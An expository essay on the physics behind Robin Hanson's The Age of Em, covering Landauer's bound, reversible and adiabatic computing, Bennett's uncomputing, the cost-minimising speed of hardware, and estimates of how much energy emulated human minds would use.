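# Reversible computing and thermodynamic limits in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

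## The emulation scenario and the physics of erasing information

*The Age of Em* (2016; revised and expanded 2018), by Robin Hanson, describes a future economy in which computer emulations of human brains do almost all the work. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University with a master's degree in physics and nine years' experience as a research programmer. Physics matters to the book because an emulated mind is a running computation that needs hardware, power and cooling. In Hanson's scenario, the cost of these strongly affects how fast the minds run and how little they earn.

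An em, in Hanson's term, is a computing device that closely mimics the signals passing through one particular human brain. Someone scans the brain, and a computer runs a model with the same connections. If the model is good enough, the em has the mental habits and style of the person scanned. Hanson assumes, without trying to prove it, that ems will be made cheaply, then applies standard results from physics, economics and the social sciences to work out what a world full of them would look like. When he has to choose a value for an unknown, he picks the most likely or the simplest. All his conclusions depend on his opening assumption, but readers can check each later step separately, and the physical steps are the easiest to check with numbers.

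An em can be copied onto blank hardware like any other software. The copy starts out identical to the original, memories included, and the two minds then diverge. Because factories can produce workers as fast as they produce machines, Hanson expects the em economy to double in a month or less. He expects the whole era to last only a year or two, but a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, would live through a thousand subjective years in each calendar year.

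In *The Age of Em*, Hanson claims that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, down to at least a millionth of human speed and up to at least a million times human speed. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains his reasoning with two ems, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice the computing power, but both need the same amount of memory to hold a brain. Cost therefore falls in proportion to speed until an em is so slow that memory makes up most of the cost, after which slowing down further saves little. From estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity, Hanson put that point somewhere between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, so the book's lower limit is at the cautious end of the range.

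Hanson expected ems to arrive while other kinds of artificial intelligence were still less than halfway to human-level ability, so em labour would be in high demand for a substantial time. In late 2026 the order looks reversed, because conventional AI is far ahead. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes an emulated fruit-fly brain of 139,255 neurons that makes a simulated body walk and groom but cannot form a memory. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covers a planned model of the human brain, but scientists have yet to collect the training data for it.

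### Landauer's bound

The known laws of nature are, to a good approximation, one-to-one, so the exact state of a system now fixes its state at any other time, past or future. Hanson (1992) infers in *Reversible Agents* that a system in one of ten possible states today will be in one of ten possible states tomorrow, never one of five. A device can therefore take many states to few only if some other part of the universe goes from few states to many.

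Entropy is the measure of this count. For W equally likely states it equals k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The total never falls. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it held before, and the least heat this releases follows in four steps:

1. Before the erasure the bit has two equally likely states, and afterwards it has one. Its entropy falls by k ln 2.
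2. The total cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
3. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q.
4. Hence Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or Q ≥ kT ln 2.

This is Landauer's bound, after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who published the argument in 1961. At 300 K, a warm room, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which a step from n equally likely states to m equally likely states releases at least kT ln(n/m) of heat, whatever the device's design. The paper adds that present computers release vastly more. In 1992, Hanson expected the loss per logic operation to drop below one bit's worth of entropy by 2015. In a later blog post, *Slowing Computer Gains*, he moved the date at which chips reach the bound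 to about 2035.

Ordinary logic erases information all the time. An AND gate has two inputs and one output, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its four possible input states produce only two outputs. As Bennett and Landauer point out in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (1985), an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10, so the input can't be recovered from the output alone.

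If all four inputs are equally likely, they carry 2 bits of information. The output is 0 three times in four, so it carries only

¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

The gate loses the difference, about 1.19 bits, so it must release at least 0.82 kT of heat, or 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. *Fredkin Gates for Finite-valued Reversible and Conservative Logics* also gives the 0.82 kT figure.

Other sources give different figures for the same gate. Hanson wrote in 1992 that it loses one bit, which matches a count of its wires, two in and one out, but would be exact only if the two outputs were equally likely. *The Minimal Work Cost of Information Processing* (2012) gives log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. This is the energy a user must have available to be sure that a single run succeeds, since an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. The average of 1.19 bits is the right figure for total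 energy use over many runs with random inputs.

The heat that erasing a bit must release depends on how uncertain the bit is. Condon and colleagues note that resetting a bit that is certainly 0 need not release any heat, and that resetting one that is probably 0 can release less than kT ln 2. But the information that removes the uncertainty lowers the heat only if it is available where the erasure happens. In their example, Eve sends copies of a random bit to Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate. When Alice clears her copy, she must release the full kT ln 2, even though Bob still has his. A gate that clears a bit without any link to the other copy must also release the full amount.

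### Computing without erasing

A gate can avoid this loss by keeping its inputs. One that turns (a, b, 0) into (a, b, a AND b) loses no information, because each output traces back to exactly one input. Such a one-to-one step is logically reversible. Bennett and Landauer describe a reversible gate by Edward Fredkin of MIT. The Fredkin gate has three input lines and three output lines. The control line passes through unchanged, and the other two swap their contents only if it carries a 1. With a on the control line, b on the second line and a preset 0 on the third, the third line outputs a AND b.

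The other two lines output leftover bits, known as garbage bits. Fredkin gates can do all the logic a computer needs, but every step adds garbage, which fills the memory during a long computation. Landauer considered a machine that kept a record of every operation and concluded that this approach would not work. As *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains, the record only postpones the erasure, because the machine eventually has to reuse the tape.

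Charles Bennett, a younger colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found the way out in 1973. His method, uncomputing, uses the garbage to retrace the computation:

| Step | Input register | Workspace | Answer register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x | blank | blank |
| Compute forwards | x | answer and garbage | blank |
| Copy the answer | x | answer and garbage | answer |
| Run the gates backwards | x | blank | answer |

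Copying the answer does not have to release the heat that Landauer's principle requires for erasure, because the answer register is certain to be blank beforehand and no earlier contents are lost. The backward run does not have to release it either, because every gate is one-to-one, so the run clears the workspace without erasing any information.

The original input remains in memory, however. A machine could clear it too if it could efficiently work it out from the answer, but Condon and colleagues point out that this can't be done for functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. The simple method also takes about twice as long as the ordinary computation, and the memory it needs grows with the number of steps.

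In 1989 Bennett reduced the memory by applying the method to itself. Divide a long computation into segments, and save the machine's whole state, a checkpoint, at the end of each. To advance by two segments, run the first, run the second, then run the first backwards to clear the middle checkpoint. That makes three runs for two segments, with only the last checkpoint left. Now treat the whole procedure as one longer segment and repeat it: nine runs for four segments, 27 for eight. In general, with k segments at each level and n levels, the machine covers kⁿ segments in (2k − 1)ⁿ runs and holds at most n(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints at a time. For a computation of 64 segments the choices include:

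| Segments per level (k) | Levels (n) | Runs | Most checkpoints held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 127 | 64 |
| 8 | 2 | 225 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 343 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 729 | 7 |

The same pattern of forward and backward runs recurs at every scale. This recursion is what Hanson means when he writes of "fractal" hardware; in *Slowing Computer Gains* he calls Bennett's construction a "clever fractal trick". (He also uses the word for the branching cooling pipes of em cities, which have nothing to do with logic.)

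In the same post Hanson cites Bennett's 1989 paper for the claim that the reversible version takes exactly as long as the original and needs extra processors and memory that grow only as the logarithm of the running time. The claim of equal time depends on doing the backward runs in the background, on other processors. Hanson had sketched such a design in 1992, with 2n processors, half of them computing forwards while the other half clear up. With k = 4 and n = 10, 20 processors would handle a stretch of about a million steps.

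That overhead looks too low. With those values, Bennett's recursion needs (7/4)¹⁰, or about 270, runs for each step of forward progress, which is more than 20 processors at normal speed can supply. *The Parallel Reversible Pebbling Game* (Blocki, Holman and Lee, 2021) also found a higher overhead. It gives a strategy for a chain of N steps in which memory multiplied by time grows as N^(1 + 2/√log₂ N). For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 500 times the figure for the irreversible version, whereas a purely logarithmic overhead would make it 20 times. A better strategy may exist. According to Condon and colleagues, nobody yet knows whether a reversible machine can always match an ordinary one in both time and memory to within a constant factor.

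The correction does less damage to the em scenario than it might seem to, because an em does not need to run a million steps between erasures. It has to erase eventually anyway, since each state of its brain is the input to the next, and a mind that runs indefinitely in a finite memory accumulates old states until it has to discard one. Hanson's 1992 design erases one stored state per "grand period", which corresponds to the reversing period in the book. With k = 10 and n = 2, the hardware does about 3.6 runs per step, holds at most 19 checkpoints and erases one state every hundred steps, whereas an ordinary machine would overwrite its state at every step. If energy is expensive enough, it could still be worthwhile to use several times the hardware for a hundredth of the erasures.

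### Reversible logic, adiabatic switching and zero energy

Hanson's full description of em hardware is "fractal adiabatically reversible". "Reversible" refers to the logic, and reversible logic alone does not keep a chip cool. Conventional circuits lose energy through the way their transistors switch as well as by deleting data, so a conventional chip could still get hot even if it ran only Fredkin gates. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* explains that engineers therefore have to design a reversible computer for low heat loss from the start.

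*Slowing Computer Gains* uses "adiabatically" to describe switching gates slowly enough that their key parameters change smoothly, in which case the energy lost per operation falls in proportion to speed. (In thermodynamics, an adiabatic process exchanges no heat; circuit designers use the term more loosely.) Bennett and Landauer illustrate the effect with a Fredkin gate made of pipes, in which a ball stands for a 1 and an empty pipe for a 0. If the gate is immersed in a viscous fluid, the drag on each ball is proportional to its speed. The energy spent is drag multiplied by distance, and the distance is fixed, so pushing the balls more slowly uses less energy. Em hardware needs logically reversible gates as well as slow switching, because slow switching cannot recover the inputs that an AND gate has discarded.

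Landauer's heat can sometimes be recovered. Condon and colleagues describe a particle in a cylinder, where the top half stands for 1 and the bottom half for 0. Slowly pushing a piston in to squeeze the particle into the bottom half erases the bit, and letting the piston slowly back out returns all the work. So a logically irreversible step can be thermodynamically reversible. This helps em builders little, because recovering the work also brings back the random bit, when the computer needed a blank one.

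Reversible computing still uses some energy. In theory, the design that comes closest to using none is the billiard-ball computer of Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, in which frictionless balls carry out logic by colliding with one another and bouncing off mirrors. Bennett and Landauer explain that it would fail because tiny errors in aim grow with each collision, and the thermal motion of the balls' own molecules would spoil the computation after a few dozen collisions. A device that nudged stray balls back into line would discard information about where they had been, which releases heat. Other designs use thermal motion to drift randomly through their computation, but without a forward push, a computation of t steps takes on the order of t² time. When Bennett and Landauer write that computation has no minimum energy, they mean that a user can make the energy use as small as desired by going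 slower. Computing at any finite speed still produces some heat, and Quanta Magazine credits Hannah Earley, then at Cambridge, with a precise calculation in 2022 of how that heat depends on speed.

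## How fast to run reversible hardware, and what computing then costs

Running a reversible computer slowly saves energy, but its owner has to buy more hardware to do the same work in the same time. The best speed depends on the prices of hardware and energy. Hanson uses this tradeoff to predict what ems cost to run and how quickly computing gets cheaper.

Hanson assumes the adiabatic rule that a gate's energy loss per operation is proportional to its speed. In *Slowing Computer Gains* he counts this loss in erased bits, at kT ln 2 each, whether or not the gate has deleted any data. The loss is proportional to speed because switching a gate moves a fixed amount of charge through a wire, so taking twice as long halves the current. Heating depends on the square of the current, so the wire gives off a quarter as much heat per second for twice as many seconds, which is half as much in total.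 Frank (2021) explains in *Reversible Computing* that a conventional chip loses the same energy per switch at any clock speed, because it connects each gate abruptly to the full supply voltage. Michael Frank worked on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories and is now at Vaire Computing, a London company that makes reversible test chips.

A gate run at half speed uses half the energy per operation and performs half as many operations per second, so it uses a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley, who co-founded Vaire, gives the same figures on the website FirstPrinciples. Two chips at half speed do the work of one at full speed for half the power bill, but the owner must buy a second chip.

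### The cost-minimising speed

Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, works out when the extra chips are worth buying. Take N processors running at speed s, with output V and total cost C, both per second:

V = Ns

C = pN + qNs²

Here p is the cost of owning and housing one processor for a second, and q is the cost of energy and cooling for one processor running at a speed of 1. The s² comes from the rule that power rises with the square of speed. Dividing gives the cost per operation:

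C/V = p/s + qs

The first term is hardware and the second is energy and cooling. A higher speed spreads the hardware cost over more operations but makes each operation use more energy. The sum is least where its derivative, −p/s² + q, is zero, which gives s = √(p/q). At that speed both terms equal √(pq), so hardware costs as much as energy and cooling together, and each operation costs 2√(pq). (Hanson's post has C/s for this last quantity where he means C/V. The two are equal only for a single processor.)

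The table shows what happens at other speeds.

| Speed, relative to the best | Cost per operation, relative to the lowest | Share spent on energy and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 2.13 | 6% |
| ½ | 1.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 1.02 | 59% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 94% |

Running at double or half the cheapest speed raises the cost per operation by 25%. Small errors in speed barely raise the cost, but they noticeably change the share spent on energy and cooling. An operator who runs 20% too fast pays 2% more per operation and spends 59% of the budget on energy and cooling. Operators would have little reason to correct that, so Hanson's half-and-half division is best read as approximate.

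Frank supports it in that rough form. He also adds an energy cost to a hardware cost that grows with the time per operation, and concludes that the total is usually lowest when the two are of the same order of magnitude, because cutting one far below the other saves little. The best speed varies with the setting. Energy is much more expensive relative to hardware on a spacecraft than on the grid, so a spacecraft's computer should run slower.

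Idle time also adds to the cost of computing, because the owner pays p whether or not the processor is working. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for converting conventional circuit designs into reversible ones, recommends the technique for highly repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy. Brain emulation fits that description well, since it means updating the same neurons over and over.

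In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also applies the equal split to factories. The same formula covers any machine whose energy loss per item is proportional to its speed.

### Why computing gets cheaper more slowly

If hardware becomes 100 times cheaper while energy prices stay the same, operations become only 10 times cheaper, because the cost per operation is proportional to the square root of p. With the same budget, a buyer can own 100 times as many processors, but the best speed for each is a tenth of what it was. The buyer therefore gets 10 times as many operations for the same total energy.

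Because of the same square root, the cost per operation falls at the average of the rates at which p and q fall. If p halves every two years and q stays constant, the cost per operation halves every four years. This is why *The Age of Em* forecasts that the cost per operation may fall only about half as fast once computing is reversible, from around 2035. Hanson treats q as nearly constant because the prices of energy and cooling have historically fallen much more slowly than the price of computer hardware.

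Hanson applies the slowdown to processors but not to memory. If memory keeps getting cheaper at the old rate, very slow ems, whose main cost is storage, gain more than fast ones. In *Slowing Computer Gains* he also considered other obstacles, such as the difficulty of programming layered chips, and doubted that they would slow progress by more than a factor of four over the next half century. For brain emulation, which suits parallel hardware, he doubted that the factor would be much more than two.

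The weak point is q, which depends on both the price of energy and how much energy a gate loses at a given speed. Engineers can reduce that loss. A smaller gate, for example, moves less charge and so wastes less energy. If designers cut this loss as fast as they cut the cost of hardware, the cost per operation would keep falling at the old rate. If they made no progress on it, the cost would fall at half that rate.

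Leakage favors running faster, because some current seeps through a transistor even when it is idle, and a slower operation gives it more time to do so. If leakage costs ℓ per processor per second, the lowest cost per operation becomes 2√((p + ℓ)q). Leakage then acts like an addition to the price of hardware, and once p is well below ℓ, cheaper hardware hardly helps. Frank (2022), in *The Reversible Computing Scaling Path*, estimated that to cut total computing costs a thousandfold, allowing for leakage and the extra work of uncomputing, manufacturing cost per device would have to fall by a factor of 59,000 and leakage by a factor of 48 million. He calls this ambitious but doable. If leakage halved every two years, that reduction in leakage would take about 51 years.

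### Why an em's cost is proportional to its speed

An em can run faster by using more processors or faster gates. With 1,000 times as many processors at the same gate speed, a kilo-em costs 1,000 times as much as an em at human speed, so an hour of subjective experience costs the same for both. Faster gates are much more expensive because power rises with the square of gate speed. Running the same processors at 1,000 times the cost-minimising speed would multiply the cost about 500,000 times.

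An em's speed can change without changing the gate speed because a brain works in parallel. Processors are faster than neurons, so a single processor can update many neurons in turn. The em's operator can speed it up by spreading the same neurons over more processors, or slow it down by using fewer. The best gate speed depends only on p and q, so it is the same for every em.

The rule fails at very low speeds, where memory dominates the cost. It must also fail at very high speeds, because designers eventually can't usefully divide the brain among more processors. Beyond that point, only faster gates can increase the speed, and the cost begins to grow more nearly in proportion to the square of the speed.

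Distance sets another upper limit on an em's speed. A signal between neighbouring neurons takes roughly a millisecond. In an em running a million times faster than a human, it would have to arrive within a nanosecond, in which light travels only 30 centimetres. At a billion times human speed, the distance shrinks to 0.3 millimetres. Adding processors takes up space, which eventually lengthens the signal delays. Given this limit, Hanson's claim that cost rises in proportion to speed, up to at least a million times human speed, is plausible, but the proportionality could not extend very far beyond that.

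The processors also have to stay in step. Frank describes work by Earley on reversible processors that run without a shared clock. They drift apart, and resynchronizing them to exchange data erases information about how far each had got. With even moderate communication, these machines lose the part of their energy advantage that grows with size and keep only a fixed factor. Processors on a shared clock avoid this problem. An em's processors would exchange signals constantly, so em hardware would probably need a shared clock.

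### When conventional chips reach their limit

In 1992, Hanson forecast that the loss per operation would reach one bit's worth in 2015, because it had fallen tenfold every five years for decades. That trend implies a loss of about 40,000 bits' worth per operation in 1992. In 2013, he gave a later date of around 2035, which he kept in the book. The forecast had slipped by twenty years between 1992 and 2013.

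That date may well slip again. In 2022, Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* put silicon chips at a few thousand bits' worth of heat per operation. Starting from 3,000, the old trend would reach one bit's worth in about 2039, but recent progress looks slower. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes more than twenty years. This compares only two designs from one company, so it is only weak evidence of the general pace.

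Frank argues that conventional chips will never get there. A transistor's gate needs about 1 to 2 electronvolts (eV) of energy to hold its state reliably against thermal noise, which is already around 100 times Landauer's bound of 0.018 eV at room temperature. Real circuits then multiply this figure:

- Fast logic uses transistors 10 to 20 times wider than the minimum.
- Stray capacitance in the transistors roughly doubles the energy, and the wires double it again.
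- Each input feeds about two transistors, and each gate drives about three others.

Together these raise the energy by a factor of about 500, to roughly 1,000 eV (1 keV) per bit, which is about 56,000 times Landauer's bound. This is well above the Scientific American figure, probably because Frank counts everything a signal has to drive in a working circuit.

If Frank is right, Hanson is wrong about what would trigger the change to reversible computing, though perhaps not about when it would happen. Chip makers would have a reason to switch as soon as conventional designs stopped improving, without waiting for one bit per operation. The industry roadmap that Frank used in 2021 ended in about 2033, close to Hanson's 2035. Reversible chips would also have an easier target, since they would only need to beat 1 keV.

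### Reversible chips so far

Vaire's Ice River is the most advanced reversible chip with published measurements. When Vaire tested it in August 2025, it used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank says it is the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recovers energy. The supply is a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum, raising and lowering the voltage gradually.

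Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in EE Times, reports that Vaire made the chip with an established 22-nanometre process and ran it at 500 MHz. A conventional driver would have used 1.41 times as much energy on the chip's adder and 1.77 times as much on a simple bank of capacitors. The adder figure is equivalent to a 29% saving, in line with Science News. Simulations had predicted a factor of two. These results show that energy recovery works in ordinary silicon, but they do not test Hanson's premise, which would require measuring the same circuit at several speeds.

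In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, Earley said the team concentrated on the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple. A second chip is meant to have more competitive logic, but the news on Vaire's website up to September 2026 includes no measurements from one. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. But Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, because the chips are slow and packing in more of them raises the cost.

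Energy savings are larger in simulations. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) found that one style of adiabatic logic used as little as about a fifth of the energy of conventional logic, at reduced clock frequencies. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), a simulated circuit recycles about 29/30 of its energy from each clock cycle to the next. Frank's group at Sandia simulated a simple circuit that lost 43 eV per transistor per cycle, which is far below 1 keV but still about 2,400 times Landauer's bound. The circuit ran at only 1 MHz, one five-hundredth of Ice River's speed.

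Superconducting circuits get closer to the bound but need refrigeration. Frank cites simulations of a reversible design from Yokohama National University that loses less than kT ln 2 per operation at around 10 MHz, even with T at 4 kelvin. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that switches using an estimated five times the physical limit at −269 °C. If that means the limit at the bit's own temperature, the energy is about 7% of Landauer's bound at room temperature. But Frank conservatively estimates that large cooling systems can use 1,000 joules for each joule they remove, which would bring the total to about 70 times the room-temperature bound. That would still be about 800 times less than 1 keV, though for a single memory bit and not a working processor.

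### Does heat have to be proportional to speed?

Frank described the proportional rule to Scientific American as the conventional wisdom, but some researchers are trying to do better. James Crutchfield and Kyle Ray of the University of California, Davis, propose storing information in the momentum of particles as well as their position. Their devices would have to run fast, finishing each operation before heat from the surroundings could scramble the motion. In their simulations, a superconducting circuit swaps the values of a bit in under 15 nanoseconds. Crutchfield expected full microprocessors within the decade, but Frank thought all such approaches were still far from practical use.

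The loss might also fall faster than speed does. Frank points to work by Subhash Pidaparthi and Craig Lent on quantum systems in which the loss drops exponentially as switching slows. He leaves open whether the circuits driving such a device would spoil the effect.

Either result would change Hanson's economics. For instance, if the energy lost per operation rose with the square of gate speed, the best design would spend twice as much on hardware as on energy and cooling. If hardware became 100 times cheaper, operations would become about 22 times cheaper, compared with 10 times under Hanson's rule, so the slowdown after 2035 would be milder.

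For very large computers, though, Hanson's rule may be the best that physics allows. Frank presents a proof by Earley that, under simplifying assumptions, no reversible machine can beat proportional scaling if it is big enough to be limited by how fast it sheds heat and must run for a long time in contact with warm surroundings. Its total computing rate grows at most as its volume to the power 5/6, against 4/6 for a conventional machine. A million times the volume would thus allow up to 100,000 times as much computing in a reversible computer, compared with 10,000 times as much in a conventional one.

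## How much energy emulated minds would use, singly and in total

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that an em at human speed would need far less if it ran on reversible hardware. He reasons from the heat that the brain gives off:

1. At Landauer's bound, 20 watts pays for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.
2. A neuron has roughly 1,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Divided among all the brain's synapses, the erasures come to more than a million per synapse in the shortest time a neuron takes to react.
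3. A synapse is unlikely to perform a million logical operations in that time.
4. Most of the brain's heat must therefore come from something other than logic, and a computer that reproduces only the brain's signals does not have to produce it.

The figure of a million depends on two quantities that scientists know only roughly. If each of the brain's 80 billion neurons has 1,000 synapses, the total is 8 × 10¹³ synapses. If each has 10,000, the total is 8 × 10¹⁴. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of brains and computers, uses 2 × 10¹⁴. The table gives the number of erasures per synapse that 20 watts could power.

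| Synapses | Reaction time 1 ms | 10 ms | 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10¹³ | 87,000 | 870,000 | 1.7 million |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 35,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| 8 × 10¹⁴ | 8,700 | 87,000 | 170,000 |

Hanson's figure requires the low synapse count and a reaction time above about 11 milliseconds. With a reaction time of one millisecond, the figure falls to tens of thousands or fewer, which still seems far more than a synapse needs for logic. Synapses are also mostly idle. Cannell estimates that each performs one operation every two seconds on average, which leaves about 70 million erasures per operation.

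Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, asked several physicists whether Landauer's bound limits the brain in this way. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Riedel was very convinced that the brain performs no more than about 10²² erasures a second. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 23, 2020*, Wolpert was more cautious and thought a rigorous calculation would take a large research project. In *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, Frank said most biological signalling wastes a lot of energy, which supports Hanson. He could not rule out that some nearly reversible chemistry also helps the brain compute, but expected its effect to be small.

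Even if the brain wastes most of its energy, an em could waste more. Its power depends on how many gate operations it needs and how much heat each gives off. Joseph Carlsmith, who ran the foundation's study, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, as he explains in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*. Emulating one particular brain could take more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each arithmetic step takes 10,000 gate operations. An em at human speed would then use:

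| Hardware | Heat per gate operation, in bits' worth | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional chips at Frank's practical limit | 56,000 | 1,600 W |
| Sandia's simulated reversible circuit | 2,400 | 70 W |
| Any hardware that loses one bit's worth | 1 | 0.03 W |
| Drexler's rod logic | 0.004 | 0.0001 W |

On these assumptions, an em uses less than 20 watts only if its gates lose less than about 700 bits' worth of heat per operation. Conventional chips would lose 80 times that much. The Sandia circuit comes within a factor of four of the limit, though its figure is per transistor and most gates have several. The last row is a design by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler for a computer made of tiny sliding rods, which has not been built. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, estimates its loss at about 0.003 kT per gate in each cycle. None of the figures includes the energy used by the extra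 runs for uncomputing.

An em's power use also depends on the cost of hardware. Under the cost-minimising rule, an em's owner spends as much on hardware as on energy and cooling. If electricity and cooling together cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 watts costs about $17.50 a year. The owner would use less than 20 watts only if the hardware also cost less than $17.50 a year. If hardware cost more, it would be cheaper to run fewer gates faster and use more energy.

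### Is the brain already near the limit?

Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limit for a computer of its size. Like Frank, he estimates that a reliable bit takes around 1 eV, more than 50 times Landauer's bound. He treats a wire as a chain of nanometre-long segments, each of which loses energy whenever a bit passes, and gets about 1 watt for the brain's wiring. He describes a synapse as an analogue device that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight, and says it needs about 100,000 charge carriers to do this with 8-bit precision despite thermal noise. Synapses add between 0.1 and 1 watt, for a total not far below the 10 watts he allows for the whole brain.

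If Cannell is right, much of the energy Hanson counts as wasted is needed for precision. A commenter on Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) doubted this, because each signal across a synapse takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions that the cell must then pump back. Cannell answered that synapses need the precision to learn, since they accumulate many small, noisy adjustments.

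An em could be digital, however. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a rebuttal by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, points out that a digital machine could multiply two 8-bit numbers by erasing at most 16 bits, which takes a minimum of about 0.3 eV. Cannell's figure for an analogue machine is about 6,000 eV. The rebuttal also argues that reliable bits need not take more energy to erase, because a machine can in principle recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive coasting through space carries its data without using any energy.

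Cannell replied that his limit applies only to conventional, irreversible computers and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. He accepts that a reversible computer could eventually beat the brain. His limit therefore does not contradict Hanson's claim, which is about reversible hardware.

His limit looks doubtful even for ordinary wires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes explains that transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch, but a wire could carry a reliable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Losses rise with the square of the voltage, so he estimates that wires on today's chips lose about a million times more energy than necessary. He thinks closing the gap would be very hard in practice.

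Another participant calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable can lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, one two-hundredth of Cannell's proposed minimum. Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the contest as a layman, wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) that he had been strongly sympathetic to Cannell's view but had become much more sceptical.

Cannell's practical objections to reversible computers are harder to dismiss. The machines have to store intermediate results, which takes space. Low-loss wiring needs either superconductors, which have to be cold, or light, whose long wavelength makes the components bulky. Errors also build up in a reversible machine until something corrects them, whereas conventional chips erase noise at every step. If one operation in a million goes wrong, the unavoidable heat from correction is only about 0.00002 bits'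 worth per operation, but keeping errors that rare in a dense, warm machine is difficult. Cannell suspected that large reversible computers would work well only away from Earth. He also described the field as roughly one researcher, Frank, and some students, a description that Vaire's test chips have made out of date.

Without reversible hardware, Hanson's claim probably fails. In a comment on his essay, Cannell estimated that a brain-sized mind running on the graphics chips of the time would use about 1 kilowatt, or 50 times as much as a brain.

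### Costs that reversible logic cannot remove

Bennett's method suits a computation that takes an input, produces an answer and stops, but a mind keeps running and acts on a world it does not control. In *Reversible Agents*, Hanson asked which erasures such an agent could not avoid.

Some goals are themselves low-entropy states. To build a bridge, a robot has to put disordered materials into order, which makes some other part of the universe more disordered. The robot could reverse this by dismantling the bridge, but that would undo its goal. It can take down the scaffolding and still have the bridge. Knowledge works in the same way. A robot that searches a maze for food can retrace its steps afterwards and undo every measurement, but if it keeps a record of where the food was, it has to leave some disorder elsewhere.

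Observation takes more energy when the world changes. If the walls of the maze move, the robot's way back may be blocked, and its record of the old route no longer matches anything it could use to undo that record. It then has to erase the record, which uses energy. Hanson proposes quickly turning detailed measurements into summaries that stay true for longer. For example, as the robot backs out of a dead end, it can undo its measurements and leave only a tag at the entrance.

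The agent must also use energy to discard old states, one per grand period in Hanson's design. To use less energy, he would first compress each state as far as possible by comparing it with the oldest other state in memory.

For an em with human senses, observation looks like one of the smallest of these energy uses, though Hanson suspected in 1992 that it would be the largest. Cannell puts human sensory input at about 10⁶ bits a second after compression, and the brain's storage at about 10¹⁵ bits. At Landauer's bound, erasing all the sensory input would take about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts. Overwriting the whole memory would take 3 milliwatts if done every millisecond and 0.03 milliwatts if done every 100 milliseconds, or less with compression. Observation would use the most energy only for an agent that took in much more data at each step relative to the size of its memory. Even the power for overwriting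 memory is tiny beside 20 watts, so an em's power use would depend almost entirely on how much heat its gates lose as they switch.

### Unsending messages

A message leaves its receiver with bits to erase, just as an observation does, but a cooperative sender can take the message back. Suppose Anna sends Ben a message and keeps a copy. Ben's hardware works on it, saves any conclusion he wants to keep, and then runs backwards until only the message is left. It returns the message, and Anna's hardware uses her copy to clear the returned one without erasing any information. Anna's hardware then runs backwards through the steps that composed the message. In the example from Condon and colleagues, Alice had to use the full energy of erasure to clear her bit because Bob's copy was out of reach, whereas returning a message brings the two copies together.

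Both sides must still have their records, so Hanson proposed that agents use grand periods of about the same length, start them at about the same time, and avoid talking near the end of one. Each agent also stores its messages, so that a message crosses the gap between them only twice, however often either agent reruns its computation. If a message takes longer than a grand period to arrive, either the sender or the receiver has to use energy to erase it.

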